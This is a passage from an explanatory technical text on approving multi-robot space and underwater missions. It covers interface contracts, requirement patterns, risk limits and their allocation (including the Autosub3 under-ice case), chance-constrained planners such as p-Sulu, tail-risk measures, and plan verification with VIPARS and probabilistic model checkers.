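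Contracts also help the approver avoid starting over when software changes. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Driving software that keeps a rover within 0.4 metres instead of 0.5, under the same assumptions, can replace the old version without a new argument about the formation. The approver still has to check the new software itself and any effects the contract leaves out. For example, if the new version makes the processor run hotter, the rover may have to stop sooner around lunar noon, when CADRE's rovers can drive for only a few minutes before overheating.

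The argument fails if an assumption is false. For example, a rover whose position estimate has drifted by a metre may be inside its corridor according to its own map but outside it on the ground. MOSAIC's robots aligned their maps once at the start and then each tracked its own position, so nothing continuously corrected disagreements between them.

Circular promises are another danger. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contracts in which each team member assumes that all the others keep their guarantees. If read carelessly, such contracts can fail to constrain the robots. If rover A promises to stay in its corridor provided rover B does, and B promises the same about A, both can leave at the same moment without either breaking its contract. The usual fix is to make each promise depend on what the other rover has done so far.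 Both rovers start inside their corridors, and each must stay inside for the next step if the other has stayed inside up to now. Neither rover can then leave first, and they can't leave together.

The third part fails when messages arrive late, as CADRE's designers acknowledge. If one rover fails during a formation drive, it has to report to the leader, which then has to send abort messages to the other rovers. Until those messages arrive, the rovers may act without coordination. Suppose rover A stops while rover B drives on at 3 centimetres per second, and each message takes ten seconds. B travels another 60 centimetres before the abort message arrives, and the deviation could reach 1.6 metres, exceeding the permitted 1 metre. That would spoil some radar data. An approver would need to check separately whether the rovers could also collide in that time.

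CADRE's designers cut the abort message to a single task number to give it the best chance of getting through. They suspect that no design could remove the problem entirely if messages can arrive late. The problem is worse if messages can be lost. Computer scientists describe this case as two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Neither general can be sure that the last messenger arrived, so no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. CADRE's design assumes that each member always has a link to the leader, though the link may be slow.

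### What the survey mission saves

If the three survey rovers cannot affect one another, checking their 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 separate histories takes 51 minutes of simulation instead of 34 years. The approver then has to show that the rovers are independent in at least four respects.

- Separate areas on the planner's map are not enough to keep the rovers apart in space. Each rover's position estimate has some error, so the areas need a strip between them wider than the errors of both neighbours combined.
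- Relay slots separate the rovers' radio use only if the relay cuts off a rover that overruns. Otherwise one long transmission delays the next rover.
- Each rover needs its own solar panels and battery. If all three recharge from the same lander, a long charge for A can shorten B's day.
- Any service they share, such as a common clock or a program that merges their maps, can pass a fault from one rover to another. Identical software adds no histories, but because of its shared design errors the approver can't treat the loss of one rover as unrelated to the loss of the next.

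A single dependence can undo most of the saving. If B and C share a relay slot, the approver has to check them together. That means checking 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 histories, plus 1,024 for A, which would take the simulator about 12 days.

A contract can save much of that time. Suppose C must wait until B has finished with the relay, and B guarantees to finish in one of four half-hour slots. If nothing else about B affects C, the approver can pair each of C's histories with four waits instead of all 1,024 of B's histories. That makes 4,096 cases for C and 1,024 each for A and B, a total of 6,144, or under two hours of simulation. The approver checks B's guarantee when simulating B's 1,024 histories.

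These figures hold only until the planner reassigns a lost rover's ground, which changes the roles of the others.

### Writing a role as requirements

In MOSAIC, a role is a set of capabilities. Scouts explore and take pictures, while scientists carry heavier instruments and follow them. A robot can fill several roles, and Oberacker and colleagues recommend that at least two robots be able to fill each one. The planner can use these roles to identify which robots can do a job, but an approver also needs to know what a robot must not do while doing it.

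Those limits have to hold however much control the operator takes. MOSAIC has three levels of autonomy, and an operator can change a robot's level at any time. At the mission level, robots choose their own objectives. At the task level, a robot carries out an assigned objective by itself. At the driver level, a person controls its movements directly. If the slope limit exists only in the route-planning software, it no longer applies once someone takes over the driving.

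Ordinary sentences make poor limits because they often leave out timing. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, collected 116 requirements from published work on space systems and rewrote them with FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic. A FRET requirement must name a component and a response. It can also specify an operating mode, a condition, a probability and a time. One of rover A's limits might read:

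*Whenever driving, RoverA shall immediately satisfy inAreaA & slopeBelowLimit.*

In logic, this becomes G(driving → (inAreaA ∧ slopeBelowLimit)), where G means "at every moment". Etumi and colleagues call this pattern "stay-in-perimeter". Its counterpart, "keep-out-zone", requires a robot to be outside certain areas during an action, and would suit the strip between two rovers' areas.

The condition word in a requirement changes what the approver has to check. "Upon" makes the requirement apply at the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" makes it apply for as long as the condition stays true. If a rover must refuse to drive *upon* finding a slope too steep, it has met the requirement after one refusal and might try again a minute later. If it must refuse *whenever* the slope is too steep, it has to refuse the second time too.

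Another pattern, "reconnect", requires a robot that loses a link to keep trying until the link returns. It sensibly doesn't require the attempt to succeed, because no rover can guarantee that, but it also sets no time limit. Experts consulted by Etumi and colleagues pointed out that a robot should eventually stop trying and do something else, such as save power. For a survey rover, the role should set a limit in minutes and state what happens next.

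The five experts also found gaps that matter for teams. The patterns included no assumptions about the environment and almost nothing on recovering from faults. FRET has no way to write "every rover must stay in contact with every other" as a single requirement. Engineers can instead write a requirement for each pair, which takes 3 for three rovers and 45 for ten. Only two of the 116 requirements included a probability, and the researchers found only one about recharging a low battery. The requirements came from 14 published sources and may not reflect what missions write internally. For example, the "stay-in-perimeter" pattern appeared only twice in the collection, but all the experts had met it often in their own work.

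### Common mistakes

Several mistakes can make a division of authority look complete when it isn't.

- A role gives a permission without a limit. "B may wait for better light" allows B to wait until its battery is empty. The role needs a latest time and a minimum charge.
- Nobody can observe a condition. "No two rovers may be in shadow at once" sounds clear, but each rover knows only about itself and the planner knows only what the last reports contained. The requirement should name who checks the condition and how old the information may be.
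- The check comes too late to help. CADRE's leader checks starting conditions across rovers just after a task begins, which is acceptable for a drive that can stop. It would not be acceptable for dropping an instrument that no rover can pick up again.
- A preference stands in for a limit. After robots slipped during MOSAIC's field trials in a Swiss quarry, the wheeled robot Husky had a high penalty for long drives in its scoring, and it mostly chose objectives nearby. A large enough reward could still outweigh such a penalty. If a long drive is unsafe, the role has to forbid it.
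- The backup lacks the skill that matters. MOSAIC had three scouts, so the role appeared well covered. But only one of them could detect rocks automatically, and water damage put it out of action before the final test. The remaining robots completed 82% of their measurement tasks, but people had to pick out the targets.
- The plan treats the operator's attention as unlimited. In the same test, monitoring, troubleshooting and remote driving took up 78% of the operator's time with four robots running. The operator was also responsible for keeping several robots from entering the same dangerous area. An approver should count that as a safety function and ask who performs it when two robots need help at once.
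- The planner takes a status report as fact. Husky's records showed it planning for 81% of the mission while it was in fact taking measurements, probably because its software had missed a confirmation that it had claimed an objective. A planner that reassigned work from "idle" robots could have sent a second robot to the same place.
- The planner treats a robot that isn't ready as one that has left the team. CADRE's task rules keep these cases apart. Rovers 2 and 3 may drive in formation as a pair only if Rover 1 is listed as not taking part. If Rover 1 is merely too hot, they wait for it.

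## Setting a risk limit and planning within it

A team can lose a rover even when it stays within every limit in its role. The tilt sensor may read slightly low, or the ground may give way on a slope the rules allow. No plan eliminates the chance of loss, so somebody has to decide what chance is acceptable. In the survey mission, the owner has set it at 3%, and the planner has to divide that among three rovers.

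### Who can accept which loss

The word "loss" covers outcomes that affect different people. If rover B tips over, its owner loses a machine, but the mission can still succeed if A and C can cover B's area. If the maps never reach Earth, the scientists lose their results, even if all three rovers are intact. If B drives into another company's lander, the damage affects someone who had no part in approving the plan.

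The owner can accept the loss of its own rover, and the scientists should have a say in what chance of mission failure is acceptable. But neither can decide for the other company how much risk to the lander is acceptable, so that limit has to come from an agreement with the company or from a regulator.

Each unwanted outcome needs its own risk limit. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) planned simulated air-taxi flights that allowed a 10% chance of missing a sightseeing area but only a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone.

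### How an under-ice survey got its limit

Britain's National Oceanography Centre had to set a risk limit after losing its underwater vehicle Autosub2 on 16 February 2005. The vehicle disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km inside the edge of an Antarctic ice shelf. A faulty vehicle can usually surface and radio its position in open water, but not under an ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, report that the inquiry into the loss asked for a formal risk process and a reliability analysis before any further campaign. The next vehicle, Autosub3, was due to go under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier.

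*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the Centre kept the job of setting the risk limit separate from planning the missions and calculating their risk. The "responsible owner", in this case the Centre's Director, set an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle. The lead scientist, who wanted the data, listed the missions and their distances. Engineers then calculated the probability of loss. The missions could go ahead if it was below the Director's limit; otherwise, the team had to reduce the risk or drop missions.

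The process bases the owner's figure on the vehicle's purchase and running costs, the cost of replacing it, how much of its working life it has used up, and the owner's appetite for risk. An old vehicle has less value left, so its owner can accept a higher chance of losing it.

Too few vehicles had ever worked under ice for the engineers to calculate the probability of loss from past losses, so they used faults instead. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) reports that eight outside experts reviewed 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history. They estimated the probability that each would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Critics had objected that earlier estimates came from Griffiths, who was close to the Autosub team. The experts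 worked separately because people who must agree as a group tend to drift toward one view.

The experts disagreed widely. One expert's estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf averaged 7% across all the faults, while another's averaged 39%. Brito and Griffiths sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists, averaged the judgements within each group and built a separate model from each. For some faults, the two groups gave similar estimates. When a loose line had wound round the propulsion motor and jammed it, the optimists put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 98% and the pessimists put it at 83%.

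The next step was to turn judgements about faults into a probability of surviving a given distance. Medical researchers use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator to calculate how many patients survive to a given time. Each death multiplies the survival estimate by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of patients still under observation. Brito and Griffiths used distance instead of time and counted each fault as a fraction of a death, equal to the experts' probability p:

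S(r) = product of (1 − pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults that occurred before distance r.

Suppose 20 records extend to 30 km and a fault at that distance has p = 0.5. The estimate is then multiplied by 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975.

Every result was far above the Director's limit. The ranges below run from the optimists' model to the pessimists'.

| Planned missions | Accepted chance of loss | Calculated chance of loss | Monitoring distance needed |
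|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The team redesigned an actuator that had failed on one mission and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. It also introduced a monitoring distance, which the vehicle covers under observation before it goes under the ice. In the optimists' model, survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km and only 2 over the next 70. A vehicle that has covered 30 km therefore has about a 0.88/0.90 = 98% chance of covering the next 70. With the distances in the table, the calculated risk met the Director's limits. But the calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten short trial missions without a fault, which it had not yet done.

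In January 2009 the vehicle made three successful trips under the glacier. On the fourth it hit the ice 55 km in and came back with a damaged nose. The vehicle's data had revealed a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Three of the Centre's own experts judged that such a collision had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. The engineers added that judgement to the model, which now gave a 5% chance of loss for each new mission and 9% for the two together. The Director approved both missions, and they succeeded.

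The 9% figure for two missions depends on how the distance is counted. The engineers used a smooth curve fitted to the updated records, S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716), with r in kilometres. They described each mission as 100 km under the ice after 48 km of monitoring. The curve gives 5% for one mission and 9% for two if the 100 km includes the monitored 48 km. If the vehicle travels the 100 km after the monitored 48 km, the same curve gives about 8% and 15%. Anyone who accepts a figure like this should check which part of the journey it covers.

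Monitoring catches faults that tend to appear soon after launch, but it does nothing about dangers that come from the vehicle's location, such as the collision. The safe return is weak evidence that the estimates were right, since a vehicle with a 20% chance of loss returns four times out of five.

The method improves on counting losses because it also uses information from near misses. A pass-or-fail record would have listed the collision as a success. Loh, Brito and colleagues (2019) later proposed a fuzzy-logic version in *A Fuzzy‐Based Risk Assessment Framework for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Under‐Ice Missions*. It can use graded judgements such as "fairly likely" where experts can't give exact probabilities.

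### Dividing the limit among the rovers

The Autosub team calculated the risk of a given list of missions and compared it with the limit. A planner can also work the other way round and treat the limit as a condition that its plan has to meet. Such a condition is a chance constraint. Let xₜ be the state of the system at time step t and Rₜ the set of states allowed at that step. The constraint is

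P(xₜ is in Rₜ at every step t) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the accepted probability of failure. The probability applies to the whole plan, not to each step. For the survey mission Δ is 0.03, and the system fails if it loses any rover.

This probability is hard to compute directly because it depends on every rover at every step. Planners get round the problem with a simple bound. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

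Adding a third event in the same way gives

P(lose A, B or C) ≤ P(lose A) + P(lose B) + P(lose C).

If the three probabilities on the right add up to at most 3%, the mission meets its limit no matter how the losses are related. Dividing Δ into shares like this is called risk allocation.

Dividing the 3% limit equally among the three rovers allows each a 1% chance of loss. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one rover is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%, so the 3% bound overstates the risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

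Equal shares can still waste time. Suppose A's area contains a ridge that A can cross with a 2% share but has to drive round with a 1% share, which takes six hours. B and C are on flatter ground and can halve their risk to 0.5% by taking detours of twenty minutes each. The shares still add up to 3%, and the team saves more than five hours of driving. If the losses are independent, the total risk is 2.98%.

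A rover can divide its share of the risk limit among its own decisions. With a 1% share and five decision points, for example, it may take a 0.2% risk at each. If it skips a measurement and takes no risk there, it can use that 0.2% later, but it can't reuse the 0.2% from a risk it took and survived.

Replanning can break this rule without anyone noticing. If a planner makes a new plan every day for ten days and limits each one to a 3% chance of losing a rover, the chance of losing one over the whole mission can reach 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%. The software has to count the risk already taken under earlier plans against the mission's limit. After the collision, the Autosub Director accepted a 9% risk on top of the risk the vehicle had already run, but he had the authority to do so.

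### Losses that come together

The sum of the shares says nothing about how many rovers the team loses at once. Give each rover a 1% chance of loss and assume independence. The chance of losing two or more is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

Now suppose that all the risk comes from one common cause, such as a software error that disables all three rovers on the same day. Each rover still has a 1% chance of loss, but the chance of losing two or more is also 1%, about 34 times as high as when losses are independent. The chance of losing at least one rover falls from 2.97% to 1%, so this team looks safer by the owner's criterion, even though it can lose all its rovers in a day.

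If a tenth of each rover's 1% chance of being lost comes from a fault common to all of them and the rest is independent, the chance of losing two or more is 0.124%, about four times the chance if all losses were independent. Such a fault could arise in the software, map or relay that the survey rovers share.

An owner who needs at least two rovers to finish the survey should therefore set a second limit, for example a 0.1% chance of losing two or more. The independent team would meet this limit, but the team with the one-tenth common fault would not. The planner can't fix that by moving risk between rovers, so someone has to remove the common cause or show that it is rarer than assumed.

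### How p-Sulu plans within a limit

Ono, Williams and Blackmore built a planner called p-Sulu that accepts goals, time limits and risk limits together. A user might ask it to reach one place by way of another within 30 minutes, with less than a 0.001% chance of failure. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies the vehicle's estimated starting position and its uncertainty, a model of how the vehicle moves and how disturbances push it about, the goals with their time limits, a risk limit for each group of goals, and a cost to minimise, such as fuel.
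2. The planner picks a time for one goal, then for the next, and drops any timetable that breaks a time limit.
3. At each time step it picks a side on which to pass each obstacle. "Stay out of this box" then becomes "stay to the left of this line", which is much easier to handle.
4. It gives each line a share δ of the risk limit and converts the share into a safety margin between the line and the planned path. The shares may not add up to more than Δ.
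5. It adjusts the path and the shares together until the cost stops falling.
6. It repeats this for other timetables and other sides. To avoid working through them all, it first calculates an optimistic cost by giving every line the *whole* risk limit. If even that cost is higher than the cost of the best plan so far, it drops the option.

The conversion in step 4 assumes that position errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The margin is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by a number that depends only on δ. With a standard deviation of half a metre, a 1% share needs a margin of 1.16 metres, a 0.1% share needs 1.55 and a 0.001% share needs 2.13. Cutting the risk a thousandfold adds less than a metre to the margin because large errors are extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution. If a wheel sometimes slips much further than the distribution predicts, the margin for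 0.001% may give far less protection than that.

Step 5 lets the planner take more risk where it gains the most from doing so. Ono, Williams and Blackmore compare the planner to a racing driver who stays close to the wall at corners, where this shortens the route, and well away from it on the straights.

In the main path-planning test, a simulated vehicle had to pass through two waypoints and reach a goal within 15 minutes without touching any obstacles. Each plan was simulated ten million times with random disturbances.

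| Accepted chance of hitting an obstacle | Measured chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.53% |
| 0.1% | 0.0964% |
| 0.001% | 0.00095% |

Every plan stayed within its risk limit and used nearly all of it. Even at the strictest setting, the ten million runs contained about 95 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. Planning took between 80 and 88 seconds. Sulu, an older planner that ignores uncertainty, produced a path that ran right along the obstacles and led to a collision in 94.1% of runs.

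A second test showed how a stricter limit can raise a plan's cost. A vehicle in a room could reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a long detour. With a 10% limit, p-Sulu planned a route through the gap, at a cost of 1.21 units. With a 1% limit, it planned the detour, and the cost tripled to 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84. An owner would want to see figures like these before choosing a limit, because most of the increase may come at a single threshold.

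Ono, Williams and Blackmore also compared other ways of handling risk, using a vehicle that had to get round one obstacle with at most a 1% chance of failure. Plans with equal shares failed only 0.022% of the time, about 45 times less often than the limit allowed. Plans with optimised shares failed 0.96% of the time and had about 8% lower cost. They took 55 seconds to compute on average, and some took much longer, while plans with equal shares took under half a second. A third method tested each plan against 100 random samples while building it. Its plans failed 12.4% of the time on average, because 100 samples can't reliably measure a 1% risk.

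They also tried replacing the limit with a penalty for hitting the obstacle, which discourages failure but doesn't cap its probability. With a low penalty, the plan went straight through the obstacle. With a medium one, the chance of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle stood. A high penalty lowered the average to 3.1%, but the worst case was still 12%.

The ten million simulated runs drew their disturbances from a bell curve, so they confirm that p-Sulu's arithmetic is correct but not that real disturbances follow that curve. The planner also checks positions only at fixed time steps, and one of its paths appeared to cut across an obstacle between two steps. Engineers can correct for this with extra margins. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, so p-Sulu is better suited to planning before departure than to making quick changes on the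 way.

### Planning for several robots

Robots that share ground can also hit one another. Theurkauf, Kottinger and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties*, address this risk by planning each robot's route separately and then checking for clashes. If the predicted positions of robots A and B come too close during some period, the planner creates two versions of the plan. In one, A must keep clear of B during that period, and in the other, B must keep clear of A. In each version, the planner replans the route of the robot that must keep clear, and it repeats the process until it finds a version without clashes.

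In a large area with 50 obstacles, this method found plans for 20 robots in 68% of attempts, with a three-minute limit on each attempt. In an open area, it found plans for 28 robots in 56% of attempts and for 30 robots in 18%. Planning for the whole team as one large machine succeeded every time for two robots but only 8% of the time for three.

Allocating risk becomes harder as the team grows. With 30 robots, each has 29 others to avoid, so an equal division leaves 1/29 of the limit for each pair. The margins become so wide that the planner may find no route. The fastest method avoids the division by drawing a circle around each robot's likely positions and keeping the circles apart. It worked best for large teams, but in a small crowded space it found no plans for four robots, while a slower, more exact calculation found plans for eight. The circle method also checks each pair separately,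 so by itself it doesn't cap a robot's total risk from all the others.

The method limits the risk of collision at each time step, not over the whole mission. A limit of 0.1% per step permits a 63% chance of collision over 1,000 independent steps. The actual plans did much better. When Theurkauf and colleagues simulated a selection of them 500 times for each robot, the collision rate over the entire route never exceeded 2%. But an owner whose limit covers the whole mission can't infer a risk that low from the per-step guarantee.

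The method also assumes that the robots' errors are Gaussian and independent of each other. Rovers that navigate by the same map don't have independent errors. If the map is shifted by a metre, the position estimates for A and B are both off by a metre in the same direction. The estimated distance between them is still correct, so their risk of colliding with each other doesn't rise, but both may drive into rocks that the plan avoids.

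### Measuring how bad the bad cases are

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure regardless of severity, so losing three rovers counts the same as losing one. Tail-risk measures, which engineers borrowed from finance, account for how bad the worst outcomes are. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) place these measures between two older approaches, worst-case and average-case planning. Worst-case planning can leave a rescue robot with no acceptable route through rubble, while average-case planning can choose a route that occasionally destroys it.

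Let X be the cost of a mission and β a small probability, such as 1%. Three measures are common:

- **Value-at-Risk (VaR)** is the smallest cost that the mission stays at or below with probability at least 1 − β.
- **Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)** is the average cost in the worst β of cases.
- **Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR)** is a more cautious figure that is never below the other two. Its formula is the minimum, over all z > 0, of ln(E[e^(zX)]/β)/z, where E means the average. The exponential gives very large costs extra weight.

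A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR. If failure means X > 0, requiring VaR to be at most zero is the same as requiring P(X ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β. CVaR and EVaR are never smaller than VaR, so a plan that keeps either at or below zero also meets the chance constraint, usually with some margin.

The two survey teams from the common-cause example show how much the choice matters. Here X is the number of rovers lost, each rover has a 1% chance of loss, and β is 1%.

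| Measure | Independent losses | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any rover | 2.97% | 1% |
| Average number lost | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| VaR | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR | 1.03 | 3 |
| EVaR | 1.45 | 3 |

The average can't tell the teams apart, and VaR prefers the one that can lose everything. CVaR and EVaR both reveal the danger.

Adding up the VaRs of individual rovers can also understate the team's risk. Each rover has a VaR of 0 because it survives 99% of the time, so the rovers' VaRs add up to 0, even though the independent team has a VaR of 1 and a real chance of losing a rover. CVaR and EVaR are coherent risk measures, for which the risk of a whole is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. An approver can therefore add up the rovers' CVaRs to get an upper bound on the team's.

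These measures don't require Gaussian errors, but they require good knowledge of rare events. The worst 1% of ten thousand simulated missions is only 100 missions, and a simulator that leaves out the common software fault will give a CVaR close to 1 instead of 3. Akella and colleagues describe a partial remedy for engineers who distrust their model, which is to plan against a wider set of possible probability distributions. This works because any coherent measure equals the highest average cost over some such set.

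The owner and the scientists also have to decide how bad each outcome would be. In the table, losing three rovers is three times as bad as losing one. If losing the last rover also means losing all the maps, it may be ten times as bad.

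## Checking a finished plan before it is sent

A planner that works within a risk limit produces a plan and an estimate of the plan's risk, both based on its model of the rovers and the ground. If the model has the wrong battery capacity, both will be wrong, and a check that reuses the model won't find the error. *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, cites experience with planning and scheduling software in which most errors were in such models.

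An approver saves time by running the cheapest checks first, since a plan with an impossible command in it doesn't need a simulation.

| Check, in order | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and flight rules | Commands that don't exist, values out of range, forbidden combinations | A valid command that sends a robot to the wrong place |
| Resources and timing | Too little charge, missed deadlines, two robots in one relay slot | Failures that depend on chance |
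| Probabilistic verification | The probability of meeting a criterion, over the cases in a model | Anything the model leaves out |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Faults that appear when the software runs on varied simulated ground | Very rare failures, and dangers missing from the simulator |
| Human review | A wrong aim, missing information, an implausible result | One wrong value among thousands |

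### Rules, resources and timing

For the syntax check, a program confirms that each command in the plan exists, that its values are in the permitted range and that the robot it addresses can carry it out. The program then checks the plan against the flight rules, which are written operating limits that no command or plan may break. For example, a flight rule might forbid driving while the instrument arm is extended.

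*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies checks like these, and some of the resource checks, to plans from language models. It treats each plan or repair that a model writes as a proposal, which becomes part of the mission only after it passes fixed tests. A plan can read well and still give a robot a job it isn't equipped for, require more energy than the robot has, put tasks in the wrong order or break an earlier commitment.

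The resource check is mostly addition. Suppose survey rover A starts the day with 500 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery. Its plan has a 200-metre drive, at 1 Wh per metre, and five measurements at 20 Wh each. That leaves

500 − 200 − 100 = 200 Wh.

A's role requires a reserve of 150 Wh, so the plan passes with 50 Wh to spare.

The timing check works the same way but should use the longest time each task may take, not the average. If A's five tasks average 30 minutes each but can take 40, A finishes after 150 minutes on average but could take 200. A check based on averages would therefore wrongly pass a plan that needs A to be finished when a relay slot opens at 180 minutes. For a team, the approver also has to compare the rovers' timetables to catch any two that are booked into the same relay slot.

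### How VIPARS checks a mission

Lyons and colleagues built VIPARS, a tool to calculate the probability that a mission will succeed, which neither of these checks gives. They built it for missions where a team may get only one attempt, such as searching a building for biological weapons.

A designer first draws the mission in MissionLab, a graphical toolkit. The robot's program is a diagram of behaviours, such as "go to this point while avoiding obstacles", and triggers that switch between them, such as "arrived". VIPARS takes as input this program, models of the robot and its sensors, a model of the environment and a performance criterion. The criterion might require at least an 80% probability that the robot ends within a metre of its goal in under 100 seconds. The robot and sensor models come from a library, and engineers calibrate them by measuring how far a real robot strays when it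 drives and turns.

Many tools check a robot's program without a model of its surroundings. In an example from Lyons and colleagues, such a tool might confirm that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire, but not that the bomb hasn't exploded.

VIPARS works as follows:

1. It translates the program into a formal notation for processes that run in parallel and exchange messages.
2. It treats every process as a loop, which does a fixed piece of work and starts again with new values. The robot's controller is one loop. The environment is another, which takes in the controller's speed commands and returns positions and sensor readings.
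3. It uses the messages between the loops to work out how one pass through each of them fits together, and merges these passes into a single sequence called the system period. If Sys is the whole system and Sys′ is one system period, then Sys = Sys′ ; Sys. The mission is one period followed by the same thing again.
4. From the system period it derives a function that turns the values at one step into the values at the next, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ).
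5. A robot never moves exactly as commanded, so its position in x is a probability distribution, which VIPARS represents as a sum of bell curves. It applies f to the distribution again and again until the time limit.
6. It adds up the part of the final distribution that meets the criterion.

The translation in step 1 is automatic, which removes a common source of error. Engineers who write a separate model by hand must also show that it matches the code, and Trinh and colleagues say how best to do this is an open question.

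Step 3 avoids searching through interleavings, the different orders in which parallel processes can act. The three survey rovers' fifteen decisions had 756,756 possible orders. VIPARS analyses one order per period and repeats it, which suits programs like MissionLab's, where every loop runs continuously. However, VIPARS checks performance but not deadlocks, so an approver worried about a fault like the one in Remote Agent would need another tool.

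Obstacles complicate step 5. For example, a rubbish bin may or may not stand on the robot's route. In some versions of the mission the robot sees the bin and swerves, and in others it drives straight on. If VIPARS mixed the two, it would apply the swerve to versions where the robot saw no bin. It therefore labels each bell curve with a "colour" and combines each position only with the sensor readings that came from it.

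These combinations multiply the number of curves, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the published tests, VIPARS limited this growth by keeping at most ten curves and dropping those with the least weight, which represent the least likely cases. Dropping them hardly affects a prediction of typical performance, but an approver with a 3% limit on losses needs to know about those unlikely cases.

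### What VIPARS predicted and what the robots did

Lyons and colleagues tested VIPARS on a two-robot mission called bounding overwatch, after an infantry tactic. One robot drives to a lookout point while the other waits. When the first robot arrives, it sends a "Cleared" message and the other robot moves. After seven moves, the leading robot is next to the target, a red bucket that represents a biohazard. The mission succeeds if both robots end within a set distance of their goals by a set time.

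The researchers ran the mission 100 times with real robots in a laboratory, with one to three bins in varying places. They compared the results with the predictions only after both were complete. Later they tested missions in which a single robot navigated with a map and a laser scanner, running each mission 50 times.

| Mission and criterion | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
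| Two robots, both within 0.5 metres of their goals | 0% | Within about 1 point of the prediction |
| Two robots, both within 2 metres of their goals | 100% | At least 99% |
| One robot, finished within 415 seconds | 18% | 76% |

For limits between 0.5 and 2 metres, VIPARS placed the overwatch mission in an "uncertain" region, where success was possible but not guaranteed. With a limit of 1.2 metres, the probability of success levelled off at about 52%, however long the robots had. Most of the large errors fell in this region, as did the 415-second result. The probability rises so steeply there that a small error in predicted speed causes a large error in probability.

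Lyons and colleagues advise designers to avoid criteria in the uncertain region. An approver can check for this by asking for the prediction at several time limits. If changing the limit by a few seconds moves the prediction from 20% to 80%, neither figure is very trustworthy. The 415-second prediction was too cautious, but a later one could be too optimistic.

The 99% result reflects one failure in 100 trials, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%. The trials therefore wouldn't show that a team meets a 3% failure limit, though they do show that VIPARS predicts these missions well at the extremes.

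For a lunar team, the overwatch model's most serious omission is message delay and loss. The mission needs six "Cleared" messages before the last move. If the radio loses 1% of messages and the robots don't resend them, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%, in which case the waiting robot would never move. Lyons and colleagues say extending the model to imperfect radio is straightforward.

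### Probabilistic model checking

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers. Where VIPARS moves a few distributions forward in time, these programs usually build every state the model can reach and calculate the probability of success from each one. Let x(s) be that probability in state s. It is 1 if the mission has succeeded and 0 if it has failed. In every other state,

x(s) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s, s′) × x(s′),

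where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′.

Suppose that each time rover B tries to reach a site, it arrives with probability 0.95, has to turn back and try again with probability 0.04, and is lost with probability 0.01. If x is the probability that B eventually arrives, then x = 0.95 + 0.04x, which gives x = 0.9896. The chance of losing B is therefore 1.04%, slightly more than the 1% chance on a single attempt. If B's share of the team's risk limit were a 1% chance of loss, this one site would exceed it.

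Real missions need far more states. In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, a drone has to find objects and deposit them before time runs out, recharging when necessary. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) reports these figures for two versions of the mission:

| Mission | States | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects in 500 seconds | 35.6 million | 77 seconds |
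| Three objects in 900 seconds | 116.2 million | 488 seconds |

Checking one property of the larger model, which covered a single drone, took between 298 and 813 seconds. Newer computers would be faster, but tracking two such drones together could require up to 116.2 million squared states, or about 10¹⁶.

For the three-object mission, PRISM calculated a probability of success between 67.87% and 76.10%. The result is a range because the model needed whole numbers for its timings, so the modellers entered each duration rounded down and rounded up, and PRISM calculated the best and worst results. The mission passes if the owner requires 65% and fails if the owner requires 80%. A requirement of 70% falls inside the range, so to decide whether the mission passes, the modellers would have to represent time more finely, which adds states to the model.

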